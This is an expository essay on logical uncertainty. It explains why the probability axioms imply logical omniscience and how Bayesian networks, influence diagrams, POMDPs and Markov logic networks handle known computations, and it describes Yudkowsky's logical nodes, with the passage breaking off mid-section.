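# Logical uncertainty in Bayesian networks, POMDPs and influence diagrams, and the case for logical induction

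## What it means to be uncertain about a known computation

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty that thinking alone could remove. Someone who knows how to multiply, but has not yet multiplied 347 by 589, may wonder whether the product is above 200,000. They already have all the information they need to work out that it is 204,383. People can be uncertain in the same way about a remote digit of pi, or about the output of a program whose code anyone can read but which takes a year to run. Empirical uncertainty, such as uncertainty about how a coin landed in another room, is uncertainty that only observing the world could remove.

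Probability theory handles the coin very well. Several standard AI tools use it to represent what an agent believes and what it should do, including Bayesian networks, influence diagrams and partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs). It is much less clear whether these tools can also handle the product and the digit, and in the 2010s a group of researchers set out to build a new theory for such cases.

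### Two ways of not knowing an output

One of that group's papers, by Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, puts both kinds of uncertainty into a single machine: a computer with a wire going in and a wire coming out, running an algorithm that the onlooker knows. The onlooker may still be unsure what will come out. Perhaps an unseen coin toss fixed the input. Or perhaps the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even, and the onlooker has not done the calculation. Sitting and thinking will never reveal how the coin fell. It will reveal the digit, given enough time, without any new observation of the outside world. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein had described the same condition a year earlier, in a report summarised in MIRI's *New report* (2015): a logically uncertain reasoner can reason as if it knows a programming language and a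 program, yet not know what the program outputs. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, where the authors of *Logical Induction* also worked.)

The digit in the example is already known to others. The mathematician David Bailey computed the first 29 million digits of pi in 1985 to test a new NASA supercomputer, as Paul Preuss recounts. Logical uncertainty therefore depends on the reasoner and on how much work that reasoner has done. A person could also resolve it by looking the digit up, which is an observation, but the uncertainty is still logical because they could work out the digit without observing anything.

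In practice, most uncertainty is partly empirical and partly logical. A programmer looking for a bug may not know which input the program received, and may not have worked out what the program does with any of the possible inputs.

### Why the probability axioms leave no room for it

*Digits of pi* (Roba and Podnieks, 2025) tests the popular belief that the decimal digits of pi behave like independent random draws, with each of the ten digits appearing a tenth of the time. Given this belief, a sensible person who has not computed the 87,653rd digit, and knows no shortcut to it, would give a probability of about 10% to the claim that it is a 7, even though the axioms of probability forbid this answer.

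If A implies B, then B is true whenever A is, and perhaps in other cases too, so P(B) equals P(A) plus the probability of those other cases. That probability cannot be negative, so P(A) ≤ P(B). Let A be "1 + 1 = 2" and let B be "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7". If B is true, it is a truth of arithmetic, so every statement, including A, implies it. A reasoner who obeys the axioms must then believe B at least as firmly as 1 + 1 = 2. If B is false, the same reasoning applies to its negation, and the reasoner must give B a probability of zero. Either way, the reasoner cannot give B a probability of 10%, or any other probability strictly between 0 and 1.

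Such a reasoner also cannot learn the digit by calculating. Each intermediate line of the calculation is a truth of arithmetic, to which the reasoner already assigns probability 1. Conditioning on that line with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, therefore changes nothing.

Bloom and Demski's *Logical Uncertainty* shows that keeping the intermediate probability and accepting the inconsistency can make a bet seem far too valuable if the rest of classical logic stays in place. Suppose someone bets on whether the googolth digit of pi (digit number 10^100) is odd, and gives each answer a probability of one half. One of the two answers is false, and in classical logic a falsehood of arithmetic implies everything, including that the bettor will win a billion dollars. The bet then seems to be worth at least half a billion dollars.

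The probability axioms have even stranger consequences for famous conjectures. *Logical Induction* opened in 2016 with two for which mathematicians had plenty of evidence, the twin prime conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with the AI model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The hypothesis had followed from the axioms of mathematics all along. The rules of probability therefore imply that anyone who accepted those axioms in 2016 and was merely confident of the hypothesis, rather than certain, was making a mistake and weighing evidence that was worth nothing, though few people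 would describe good mathematicians that way.

A logically omniscient reasoner is certain of every logical consequence of what it believes. Eells's *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence* explains why one cannot drop this requirement and keep the rest of probability theory. Omniscience amounts to two conditions. Every logical truth has probability 1, and the probability that either of two logically incompatible claims is true is the sum of their probabilities. Together with the rule that no probability is negative, these are the axioms of probability. Beliefs that obey them are called coherent, and a coherent reasoner gives every provable statement probability 1. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter version of the logical induction paper, states that reasoners cannot be uncertain about logical facts so long as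 their beliefs respect basic logical constraints. Allowing that uncertainty therefore requires relaxing some of the constraints.

### The bookie who knows one more theorem

Giving up a constraint has a drawback, because the best-known defence of the axioms is that a person whose degrees of belief break them is open to a sure loss from betting. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti made this argument using Dutch books. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable at the person's own odds, that together guarantee a loss however the world turns out.

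Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookie can make a Dutch book without knowing more than the victim about matters of fact, because skill in logic and mathematics is enough. Suppose that someone who has not multiplied 347 by 589 will buy or sell, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the product is above 200,000. The product is 204,383, so a bookie who works it out buys the ticket and gains 50 cents in every possible state of the world. A gambler who has peeked at a coin also expects to win, but that is not a Dutch book, since the coin could have landed the other way. The bookie needs only one theorem that the victim lacks. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing Eells, conclude that only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from classical Dutch books, and that the classical requirement is therefore implausibly strong.

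### Attempts to weaken the rules

The statistician I. J. Good recognised the problem in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* and proposed a weaker form of coherence that a limited reasoner could satisfy. In *The accumulation of imprecise weights of evidence*, Good (2003) recalled stressing in the 1950 book that personal probabilities are only partially ordered, so a person may have no settled view about which of two claims is more probable. Good also used the term rationality of "type two" for rationality that takes into account the time and effort of thinking or calculation.

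In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of the modern theory of personal probability, considered a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory so that it allowed for the cost of thinking, "or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, remarking that the difficulty is entirely general, not specific to pi.

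Hacking's remedy was to make the rules bind only where the person knows that they apply. The usual axioms can be written in terms of logical possibility: a claim has probability 1 if its negation is impossible, and the probabilities of two claims add up if they cannot both be true. Hacking replaced logical possibility with "personal" possibility. A sentence is personally possible for someone who does not know it to be false. In the sense of knowledge Hacking needed, a person may know p, know that p implies q, and know how to draw the conclusion, yet still not know q because they have never put the two together. Hacking also attached probabilities to sentences rather than to the propositions they express. On the usual understanding, "347 × 589" and "204,383" pick out the same number in every possible world, so swapping one for the other in a sentence leaves the proposition unchanged, but a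 person can accept the sentence with one expression and doubt it with the other.

This permits 10% as an answer about the digit, but it permits almost any other answer too. A person who knows that the 87,653rd digit is exactly one of the ten can, under Hacking's rules, choose any ten probabilities that sum to 1, including 97% for a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues object that every proposal that only suspends P(A) ≤ P(B) until someone has proved that A implies B leaves open which probabilities to hold in the meantime. They trace to Savage a natural further requirement, that without better knowledge the probability should match the rate at which similar claims are true.

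Eells found Hacking's axioms much too weak for a different reason. Hacking had also revised the Dutch book argument so that the bookie cannot know more about logic than the bettor. But then a person who has not noticed an inconsistency in their beliefs faces only bookies who have not noticed it either, and counts as rational. The revised argument therefore requires only that people not know they are incoherent.

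In 1983, Daniel Garber had proposed a firmer line between the logical truths a reasoner must be certain of and those it may doubt. He was trying to solve a puzzle from the history of science. Astronomers knew of the anomalous advance of Mercury's perihelion (its point of closest approach to the Sun) long before Einstein's theory of gravitation explained it, and physicists took the match as strong support for the theory. Yet evidence that already has probability 1 cannot raise the probability of anything. Garber answered that the physicists had learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the anomaly, which only a reasoner who is not logically omniscient can discover. He therefore required certainty about truths that depend only on words such as "and", "or" and "not", and let the reasoner be unsure of other logical truths. Eells objected that this puts the line in the wrong place, because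 Garber's reasoner must be certain of even enormously long truths of the first kind but may doubt "for all x, if x is F then x is F".

Eells thought the complexity of a logical fact should determine whether a rational person must see it or may miss it, but did not try to define a measure of complexity. Logical induction, the market-based theory that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, comes close to implementing this idea, since it protects the reasoner only against bookies whose strategies a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length.

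### Agents smaller than their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to argue against treating this uncertainty as a mere shortage of effort, a human defect that a better-built agent would reduce as it approached the ideal of omniscience. Alexei plays a video game from outside it, sending in button presses and seeing pixels come out, and he can hold the whole game in his mind. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows how a given game would respond to a given press, so all his uncertainty is empirical. Emmy is an embedded agent, which means that she is part of the world she reasons about and tries to affect, and is smaller than that world.

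A textbook Bayesian agent starts with a complete list of the ways the world could be and rules out those that contradict its observations. Emmy cannot store even one fully detailed entry on that list, because the entry would have to describe Emmy too. As MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* explains, a fully detailed self-model would be as big as the whole agent, so it cannot fit inside the agent's head. Listing every possibility is infeasible even when the agent is very small. A memory of 100 bits has 2^100 possible states, so it has no room for a separate probability for each of its own states, let alone for the states of anything else.

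The same essay qualifies the argument from size, since a compact description may fit where a detailed model does not. Emmy might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting state of the universe, and so be empirically certain which universe she inhabits, but still not have time to work out most of what follows from that description. Her remaining uncertainty would then be entirely logical. Other agents add a further difficulty, because if two agents each try to predict the other by running the other's program in full, neither calculation ends.

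An embedded agent can be omniscient about a small enough subject, as many people are about noughts and crosses, but not about its whole world. Faster hardware does not change this, because the hardware is also part of the world.

### The standard models

The models that AI researchers commonly use for belief and choice all assume the probability axioms. We can introduce these models with a small machine that tosses a hidden coin. The machine multiplies 347 by 589 if the coin lands heads and by 588 if it lands tails, so the product is odd on heads and even on tails. It sends the result to a screen that displays only "odd" or "even", but one time in ten a fault makes the screen show the wrong word.

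A Bayesian network is a directed graph of variables in which each variable carries a table of probabilities given its parents, the variables with arrows into it. Here the coin C has an arrow to the product's parity O, and both O and the fault F have arrows to the screen S. The tables together define one joint distribution over everything:

P(C, F, O, S) = P(C) · P(F) · P(O | C) · P(S | O, F).

If the screen shows "odd", the probability of heads rises from 50% to 90%. A Bayesian network is more compact than a plain list of possibilities because each table includes only a variable and its parents.

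D-separation is the rule for reading from the graph which variables are independent, given what an observer has seen. Two variables are independent if each path between them has a variable that blocks it. An observed variable blocks a path when the arrows run through it (a → m → b) or out of it in both directions (a ← m → b). Where two arrows meet head to head (a → m ← b), the middle variable blocks the path until the observer sees it or something downstream of it. So an observer who has read the parity directly from the wire learns nothing more about the coin from the screen. The coin and the fault are independent until the observer looks at the screen, and dependent afterwards. If the screen shows "odd", an observer who then learns of a fault can infer that the coin fell tails.

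An influence diagram is a Bayesian network with added nodes for decisions and utility. Suppose a player bets on the coin, winning a dollar for a correct call and losing a dollar for a wrong one. An arrow from the screen to the decision node means that the player sees the screen before betting, and arrows from the coin and the decision lead to the utility node. Solving the diagram means finding the best decision for each thing the player might see. Here the player should bet on heads after "odd" and on tails after "even", which gives an expected gain of 80 cents. Without the screen the expected gain is zero, so seeing it is worth 80 cents.

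A POMDP extends this to acting over time when the state is visible only through noisy observations. It consists of states, actions and observations, with probabilities for how actions change the state and for what the agent then observes, and a reward for each step. The agent carries a belief b, a probability for each state, and after taking action a and observing o it computes a new belief,

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s).

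Suppose the player may look at the screen repeatedly at 10 cents a look, each with an independent chance of a fault. After one "odd" the player's belief in heads is 90%, and after two it is nearly 99%. If the player had to bet right after a second look, that look would not raise the expected winnings, because no result would give the player a reason to switch sides. But the player can look again, and if the first two looks disagree, a third is worth its 10 cents. The best plan is therefore to keep looking until one word has appeared two more times than the other.

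## How standard graphical models treat a known computation

The coin machine contains a known computation. In its network, the table for the parity O has only 0s and 1s, because "odd" has probability 1 after heads and 0 after tails. A variable whose parents fully determine its value is called a deterministic node, and such nodes are the usual way to put a computation into a Bayesian network.

### Multiplication as a deterministic node

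Let X and Y be three-digit numbers and let Z be their product, with arrows from X and Y to Z. The table for Z is

P(Z = z | X = x, Y = y) = 1 if z = x · y, and 0 otherwise.

If an observer sees that X is 123 and Y is 456, then Z has probability 1 of being 56,088. This answer comes from a single row of the table. Someone who has only read the inputs would use the same network, and get the same probabilities from it, as someone who has finished the multiplication.

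Hiding an input brings back uncertainty, but only about that input. If the observer knows that Y is 456 and knows nothing about X, the product could be any of 900 multiples of 456. The network still assigns probability 1 to the product being divisible by 19, even if the observer has not noticed that 456 is 19 times 24.

The network gives an equally definite answer when the observer reasons from the product back to the inputs. Suppose X and Y are primes, X is smaller than Y, and the observer sees only that Z is 8,633. The probability that X is 89 and Y is 97 is then 1, because no other pair of primes has that product. If the primes had a thousand digits each, the posterior would still assign probability 1 to a single pair, but finding that pair would require factoring a number of about two thousand digits.

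Modellers rarely write out a full multiplication table for two three-digit inputs, which would cover 810,000 pairs and require multiplying every pair, including 123 and 456. They store the rule "multiply", or they build the product from small parts as a chip designer does, with a node for each logic gate and a four-row table for each node. Anyone can write those small tables without multiplying 123 by 456, and they fix the same probabilities for the product. The problem applies to Bayesian reasoning in general. As Bloom and Demski point out, to evaluate the probability of some evidence given a hypothesis, one has to know what the hypothesis implies.

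### Belief and choice without effort

A POMDP treats the multiplication in the same way. Let the state be a pocket calculator's two inputs and its result. The agent starts out certain that these are 123, 456 and 0. It presses the multiply key, which replaces the result with the product. The sum that updates the agent's belief has only one nonzero term, so the agent is certain that the result is 56,088 before it looks at the screen. The screen then shows 56,088, an observation that had probability 1 and so doesn't change the agent's belief. The agent would therefore pay nothing to look at the screen, whereas in the coin game a look was worth paying 10 cents for.

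Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) divide a POMDP agent into a state estimator, which computes the new belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. Their example is an agent in a corridor of four squares, with a goal in the third. The agent can recognise the goal, but the other squares look alike, and one move in ten goes the wrong way. The agent starts with a belief of one third in each square except the goal. If it moves east and does not see the goal, its beliefs for the four squares become 10%, 45%, 0% and 45%. If it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 10%, 16.4%, 0% and 73.6%.

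Updating the belief in a POMDP with n states can take around n² multiplications per step. The definition of a POMDP does not include the time or computation this requires, so the agent in the model has the exact new belief immediately.

In an influence diagram, the modeller also assumes that the agent finds the best action. Suppose a safe holds $1,000 and a player has one try at its six-digit code. The lock runs a known program on the code and opens if the output matches a number printed on the door, which happens for exactly one code. The diagram needs a decision node for the code and a utility node for the prize, but no chance nodes, because nothing about the lock is hidden. Solving the diagram means picking the code with the highest utility, so the diagram gives the game a value of $1,000.

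A player who can test one code a second on a copy of the program may need more than eleven days to find the right one. If the player must choose at once, the chance of being right is one in a million, which is worth a tenth of a cent. The diagram is the same in both cases, and it assigns no value to a hint about the code.

### A formula inside a network

Even a network with no deterministic nodes can fix a probability that its user has not yet computed. Gregory Cooper's paper *A method for using belief networks as influence diagrams* begins with three variables in a chain, A → B → C. A has probability 0.4. B has probability 0.8 if A is true and 0.1 if it is false, and C has probability 0.7 if B is true and 0.2 if it is false. These five numbers complete the model and fix the probability of A given C at 0.62, but a reader who has only just seen them does not know that yet. The reader's uncertainty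 about the 0.62 is logical, and no variable in the network represents it.

In that example a minute's work closes the gap. To see how wide it can be, take the formula

(x1 or x2) and (not x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3).

Three fair coins decide whether x1, x2 and x3 are true. The network has a deterministic node for each bracketed clause, and an output node that is true when all three clauses are. If x2 is false, one of the first two clauses fails, whatever x1 is. So x2 must be true for the formula to be true, and the last clause then requires x3 to be true. Since x1 can be either, two of the eight equally likely outcomes make the formula true, and the output node has probability 2/8 of being true.

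With n coins, the probability that the output is true is the number of assignments that make the formula true, divided by 2ⁿ. It is above zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable, meaning that at least one assignment makes it true. The 2/8 describes how often the output would be true if someone kept tossing the coins. It is not a degree of belief that the formula is satisfiable, which is a logical question whose answer here is yes.

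The network grows slowly as formulas get longer. A single output node with a thousand parents would need a table of 2^1000 rows, but a chain of two-input "and" nodes computes the same result with far fewer. A formula with 300 variables and 1,000 clauses of three terms each then needs about 12,000 rows, but it has 2^300 possible assignments, far too many to check one by one. Someone could write down every table correctly and still not know whether the output's probability is zero. If it is zero, the formula is unsatisfiable, and conditioning on a true output would mean dividing by zero.

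### How hard the standard questions are

Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of problems for which one can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP. Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is also NP-hard. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that this is essentially because such networks can encode satisfiability problems.

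*A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* explains that the result concerns the worst case, for networks of any shape and with any set of nodes as evidence. Some classes of network are much easier. If there is never more than one path between two nodes, and no node has many parents, a method called belief propagation gives exact answers in polynomial time. The network for the three-clause formula does not qualify, because x1 and x2 both feed into the first two clauses, which creates a loop.

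Exact inference can also be hard when satisfiability is trivial. Kwisthout and de Campos, in *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, use formulas in which every clause has the form "a or b", with no negated variables. Making every variable true satisfies any such formula. For long formulas, however, deciding whether more than half of all assignments satisfy the formula is at least as hard as any problem in NP. For example, only 7 of the 16 assignments satisfy the clauses (a or b), (a or c), (a or d) and (b or c), which is fewer than half. In a network, this question can be answered by computing the probability that all the clause nodes are true.

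Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximate answers are hard to find as well. Let p be the true conditional probability. Huggins defines an absolute approximation as a number between p − ε and p + ε, and a relative approximation as one between p/(1 + ε) and p(1 + ε). Finding either kind with a deterministic algorithm is NP-hard. No randomised algorithm can find either kind with high probability in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP efficiently. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Inference* adds that the result for absolute approximation requires ε to be less than 0.5, since an answer of 0.5 is always within 0.5 of p.

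The three-clause formula shows how even a crude approximation could be used to find a satisfying assignment. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability to within 0.4. Given a true output, x2 and x3 are certain to be true, so their estimates are at least 0.6 and the user sets both to true. The true probability for x1 is one half, so its estimate could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9, but either value of x1 will do. For a longer formula, the user would go through the variables in turn, give each the value with the higher estimate, and add that value to the evidence. A value with an estimate of 0.5 or more has a true probability of at least 0.1, so some satisfying assignment includes it. If the finished assignment doesn't satisfy the formula, no assignment satisfies it.

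This argument depends on observed evidence. Without it, tossing the coins 10,000 times almost always gives the output's probability to within two percentage points. Relative approximation is hard even without evidence, because the estimate must be zero exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, state that approximation is hard even with a single evidence node if the network may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without such probabilities, they found a randomised algorithm that gives a relative approximation in polynomial time. Huggins describes the condition using the ratio of the highest to the lowest probability in the table for each value of each variable. The largest of these ratios must be no greater than some polynomial in the size of the network. For the faulty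 screen in the coin game the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. For a deterministic node it is 1/0, which has no bound, so the guarantee excludes networks that contain a known computation.

Adding a little noise does not solve this problem. If each gate in a 1,000-gate circuit goes wrong one time in a hundred, the ratio is only 99 (0.99 to 0.01). But the chance that no gate goes wrong is about one in 23,000, so the network describes an unreliable machine whose output has little to do with the formula.

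Planning in a POMDP is even harder. Researchers already knew how to find an optimal policy in polynomial time for an agent that always sees the state. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987), in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*, showed that the problem is PSPACE-complete when the agent sees the state only partially and acts for a limited number of steps. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with polynomial memory and unlimited time. They also showed that an agent most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy efficiently, even after unlimited computation in advance.

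A plan must specify an action for every sequence of observations the agent might make, and Kaelbling and colleagues represent it as a tree. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2^1023 different ten-step trees, although in practice a planner can usually discard most of them. Finding a nearly optimal policy isn't easy either. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, polynomial-time algorithms are unlikely to guarantee a policy within a constant factor or a constant amount of the best, and for some versions they provably cannot.

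Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* that, when the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can always tell whether a planning problem has a plan whose chance of success exceeds a given threshold. Their later paper, *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003), covers the corresponding question for infinite-horizon POMDPs, whether or not the agent discounts future rewards.

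The 2003 result rules out approximation only for undiscounted rewards. Discounting makes approximation possible because distant rewards hardly count. If rewards are at most 1 per step and each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the first hundred steps adds less than 0.0003 to the total, and a planner can ignore it. Some undiscounted questions also have approximate answers. *Decisiveness for Countable MDPs and Insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes, to any desired precision, how low a policy can make the probability of reaching a bad state.

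These models would be logically omniscient even if every inference were easy. Multiplication is easy, and the network still gives 56,088 a probability of 1 before anyone has multiplied. The hardness results do rule out a natural defence of the models, that users can run the inference first and then hold the beliefs the model prescribes. In many cases they cannot, and none of these theorems specifies what they should believe in the meantime.

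### Languages that can express more

A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so it cannot state a rule about all numbers or all patients. First-order probabilistic models can, because they are templates that generate a network for whatever objects are present. A single rule, such as "the total of an invoice is the sum of its lines", covers invoices that the modeller has never seen. But given the lines of an invoice, the model still assigns probability 1 to the correct total, whether or not anyone has added them up.

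Markov logic networks, which Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos proposed in 2006, allow rules to have exceptions. The modeller writes formulas in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", and gives each formula a weight. A possible world ω then has probability

P(ω) = (1/K) · exp(Σᵢ wᵢ · nᵢ(ω)),

where wᵢ is the weight of formula i, nᵢ(ω) is the number of cases in which it holds in that world, and K makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take the one formula "if A then B" with a weight of ln 3. Three of the four combinations of truth values satisfy it, and these have probability 0.3 each. The combination that breaks it, with A true and B false, has probability 0.1.

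Markov logic networks work well for rules about the world that have exceptions, such as "friends of smokers smoke". They can't express uncertainty about whether A logically implies B, because every possible world in the model is logically consistent, so any sentence that is true by logic alone has probability 1, however long it is. If the modeller enters the rules of multiplication without exceptions, 56,088 again has probability 1. If the modeller allows exceptions, the model describes a world in which arithmetic sometimes fails, rather than the uncertainty of someone who has yet to do a calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that each Markov logic network covers a restricted domain, whereas logical induction covers all logical sentences.

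Assigning probabilities to every sentence of arithmetic removes the restriction on subject matter but doesn't solve the problem. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) consider coherent probabilities for all sentences in the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If a program halts, a step-by-step record of its run amounts to a proof of what it outputs. Peano arithmetic can therefore prove the output of every program that halts, so coherent beliefs must give that output probability 1. No computer could calculate coherent probabilities for all the sentences.

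The larger language does allow some new uncertainty. The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that any coherent assignment of probabilities is equivalent to a weighted mixture of complete and consistent ways of deciding which sentences are true. These differ only on sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute. A coherent assignment can therefore give intermediate probabilities to those sentences, but not to a claim about a digit of pi, which a calculation would settle.

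A probabilistic program can make random choices, and it represents the distribution of outputs that those choices produce. Loops and recursion let it describe models with no fixed number of variables. A program that tosses a fair coin to decide whether to multiply 347 by 589 or by 588 has two possible outputs, 204,383 and 204,036, each with probability one half. Without the coin toss, it has one output, with probability 1.

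AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, takes this approach to its limit, and no computer could run it. As Demski and Garrabrant describe it, AIXI considers every program that might be producing its observations and gives more weight to shorter ones, so a program ten bits shorter gets about a thousand times as much weight. AIXI is uncertain about which program it faces, but never about what a given program would output.

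A reasoner can assign probabilities to first-order sentences without being logically omniscient, but only by giving up coherence. *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (2020) derives probabilities from the sentences that a resource-limited prover has refuted and the examples in which a limited checker has found sentences to be true. These probabilities may differ for two logically equivalent sentences.

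### What the variables stand for

Under the standard interpretation, Bayesian networks, POMDPs and influence diagrams cannot represent uncertainty about a known computation. But that interpretation is a choice about what the variables mean, and a modeller can choose another. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* observes that the rules for processing a network's nodes are clear, but the meaning of the nodes is less so. It adds that if the universe is deterministic, one could regard every probability as uncertainty about what the laws of physics imply. A modeller who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads may therefore already be expressing uncertainty about the result of a calculation that nobody has done.

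Williamson (2001), in *Bayesian networks for logical reasoning*, lets the variables stand for logical sentences and builds the network on the graph of a proof. Rules of inference need only a few premises, so each node has few parents and the tables stay small. If a theorem follows from an unproved lemma, a user who gives the lemma a probability of 70%, and the theorem a 20% chance of being true if the lemma is false, should give the theorem 76%. Numbers like these can help in deciding which proof to attempt. But once the graph contains a proof of the lemma from axioms that the user accepts as certain, the lemma's probability must be 100%.

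A modeller can do something similar with 123 × 456 by removing the arrows from the inputs to the product and giving the claim "the product is above 50,000" a probability of, say, 60%. The axioms allow this because no table now connects the claim to multiplication. They would also allow 5% or 99%, and the network has no rule for how the probability should change once the modeller has worked out that 100 × 456 is 45,600.

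## Adding nodes for the outputs of abstract computations

Removing the arrows into a product's node and choosing a probability by hand can represent doubt about a single calculation, but this fails when the same calculation happens twice. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, used an example with two calculators to show why in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), and proposed giving the abstract calculation its own node.

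### One product on two planets

Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are both about to compute 123 × 456. An observer has inspected every transistor in both machines but has not done the multiplication. If the observer then sees 56,088 on the Mars calculator, they will expect the same number on Venus, and can conclude this before light could travel between the planets. No signal has passed between the calculators, but the observer has learned what 123 × 456 equals.

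A network that contains only the physical events cannot represent this inference from one display to the other. Each calculator's initial state has an arrow to its display, and the two initial states may share a cause, such as the factory that made both machines. Every path between the displays runs through an initial state that the observer has seen, so by d-separation the displays are independent given those states. This causes no problem if each display has a deterministic table, because both displays then have probability 1 of showing 56,088. But the independence conflicts with the inference once the modeller replaces those 1s with lower probabilities to reflect uncertainty about the answer.

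*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) gives a numerical example in which calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune both compute 678 × 987. A trustworthy source says the product is either 669,186 or 669,168, and the observer gives each a probability of one half. If the displays were independent, there would be a 25% chance that Mongolia shows the first number and Neptune the second. A ticket paying $100 in that case would then be worth $25, but nobody who trusts the calculators would pay even ten cents for it.

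The repair is a node R for the result of the computation, with arrows to both displays. It is a logical node, meaning that it stands for the output of an abstract computation and not for a physical event. For an observer who has inspected both machines, the joint distribution of the result and the displays M and V is

P(R, M, V) = P(R) · P(M | R) · P(V | R).

Reading M changes the observer's belief about R, which in turn changes their belief about V. Inspecting the transistors does not block this path, because R is not a fact about transistors. The node must stand for a fully specified computation, such as 123 × 456, rather than multiplication in general, whose output varies with its inputs.

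The same node can weigh conflicting evidence. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* mentions three slightly unreliable calculators, of which two show 56,088 and one shows 56,086. Suppose that each is right with probability 0.99 and shows the other of these two values by mistake with probability 0.001, and that the two values start out equally likely. Then

P(56,088 | displays) / P(56,086 | displays) = (0.99 · 0.99 · 0.001) / (0.001 · 0.001 · 0.99) = 990.

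The first display makes the odds 990 to 1, the second raises them to 980,100 to 1, and the third, which shows a different answer, brings them back to 990 to 1. A fourth calculator of the same make would show 56,088 with probability 98.9%.

Nobody can observe R directly. Yudkowsky treats mental arithmetic and work on paper as physical processes that depend on R, much like the calculators. A reasoner can therefore learn from doing the sum, unlike a coherent reasoner with arithmetic built in.

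Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number and has no probability. Yudkowsky replies with a choice between two gambles. The player dies in the first if 678 × 987 = 669,186, and in the second unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row, which happens one time in sixteen. Someone who has not done the multiplication should prefer the first gamble, and a series of such choices would show that the person treats that equation as having a probability near one half. The argument supports assigning some probability but gives no rule for choosing it. For the starting probabilities in P(R), Yudkowsky suggests asking a human mathematician. Logical induction later offered a way to compute such numbers.

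### Worlds that arithmetic rules out

In the faulty calculators example, half of the initial probability goes to impossible worlds in which 123 × 456 is 56,086. The distribution still satisfies the axioms of probability because no table connects R to the rules of multiplication.

Philosophers had already considered worlds of this kind. In the standard logic of knowledge, a person knows whatever is true in every world compatible with what they know, which makes everyone logically omniscient. In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Jaakko Hintikka avoided this conclusion by admitting worlds that merely look possible, which he described using Veikko Rantala's urn models. Checking a sentence such as "for every number there is a larger one" is like drawing objects from an urn, one for each "every" or "there is". The contents of the urn stay the same between draws in an ordinary world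 but may change in one of Rantala's models. A reasoner who makes only a few draws may not notice the difference, so a world can look possible despite containing a contradiction that would appear only after more draws.

The economist Barton Lipman started from choices instead of sentences. Suppose someone will pay more for a ticket that wins if 123 × 456 is 56,088 than for one that wins if 56,088 ÷ 456 is 123. The two tickets win in exactly the same possible worlds, so no probabilities over possible worlds can explain the difference in price. A state in which the first claim is true and the second is false can explain it. In *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience* (1999), Lipman showed that, under weak conditions, an agent's preferences can be used to derive a set of states, some of them logically impossible, over which the agent acts as if maximising expected utility. Because the conditions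 are weak, the result allows many patterns of choice, including foolish ones, and doesn't specify what a reasoner who is not logically omniscient ought to believe.

Yudkowsky adds the restriction that a reasoner should give no weight to worlds that contain a visible contradiction. A mathematician could sensibly reason about a world in which Fermat's Last Theorem was false before anyone had proved it, but not after, because the proof makes the contradiction visible. A world in which two reliable calculators get different answers to the same sum also contains a visible contradiction, and the shared parent R rules it out. This restriction is weaker than coherence, and a limited reasoner might satisfy it, but it requires an account of which contradictions count as visible, and the graph does not contain one.

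### Links between computations

In the faulty calculator example, 56,086 was never a possible answer, because the last digit of 123 × 456 is the last digit of 3 × 6, which is 8. Someone who notices this should drop the odds of 990 to 1 and rule 56,086 out. A modeller can allow for this by adding a node for the product's last digit, with an arrow from R, and setting that node to 8 once someone has multiplied 3 by 6.

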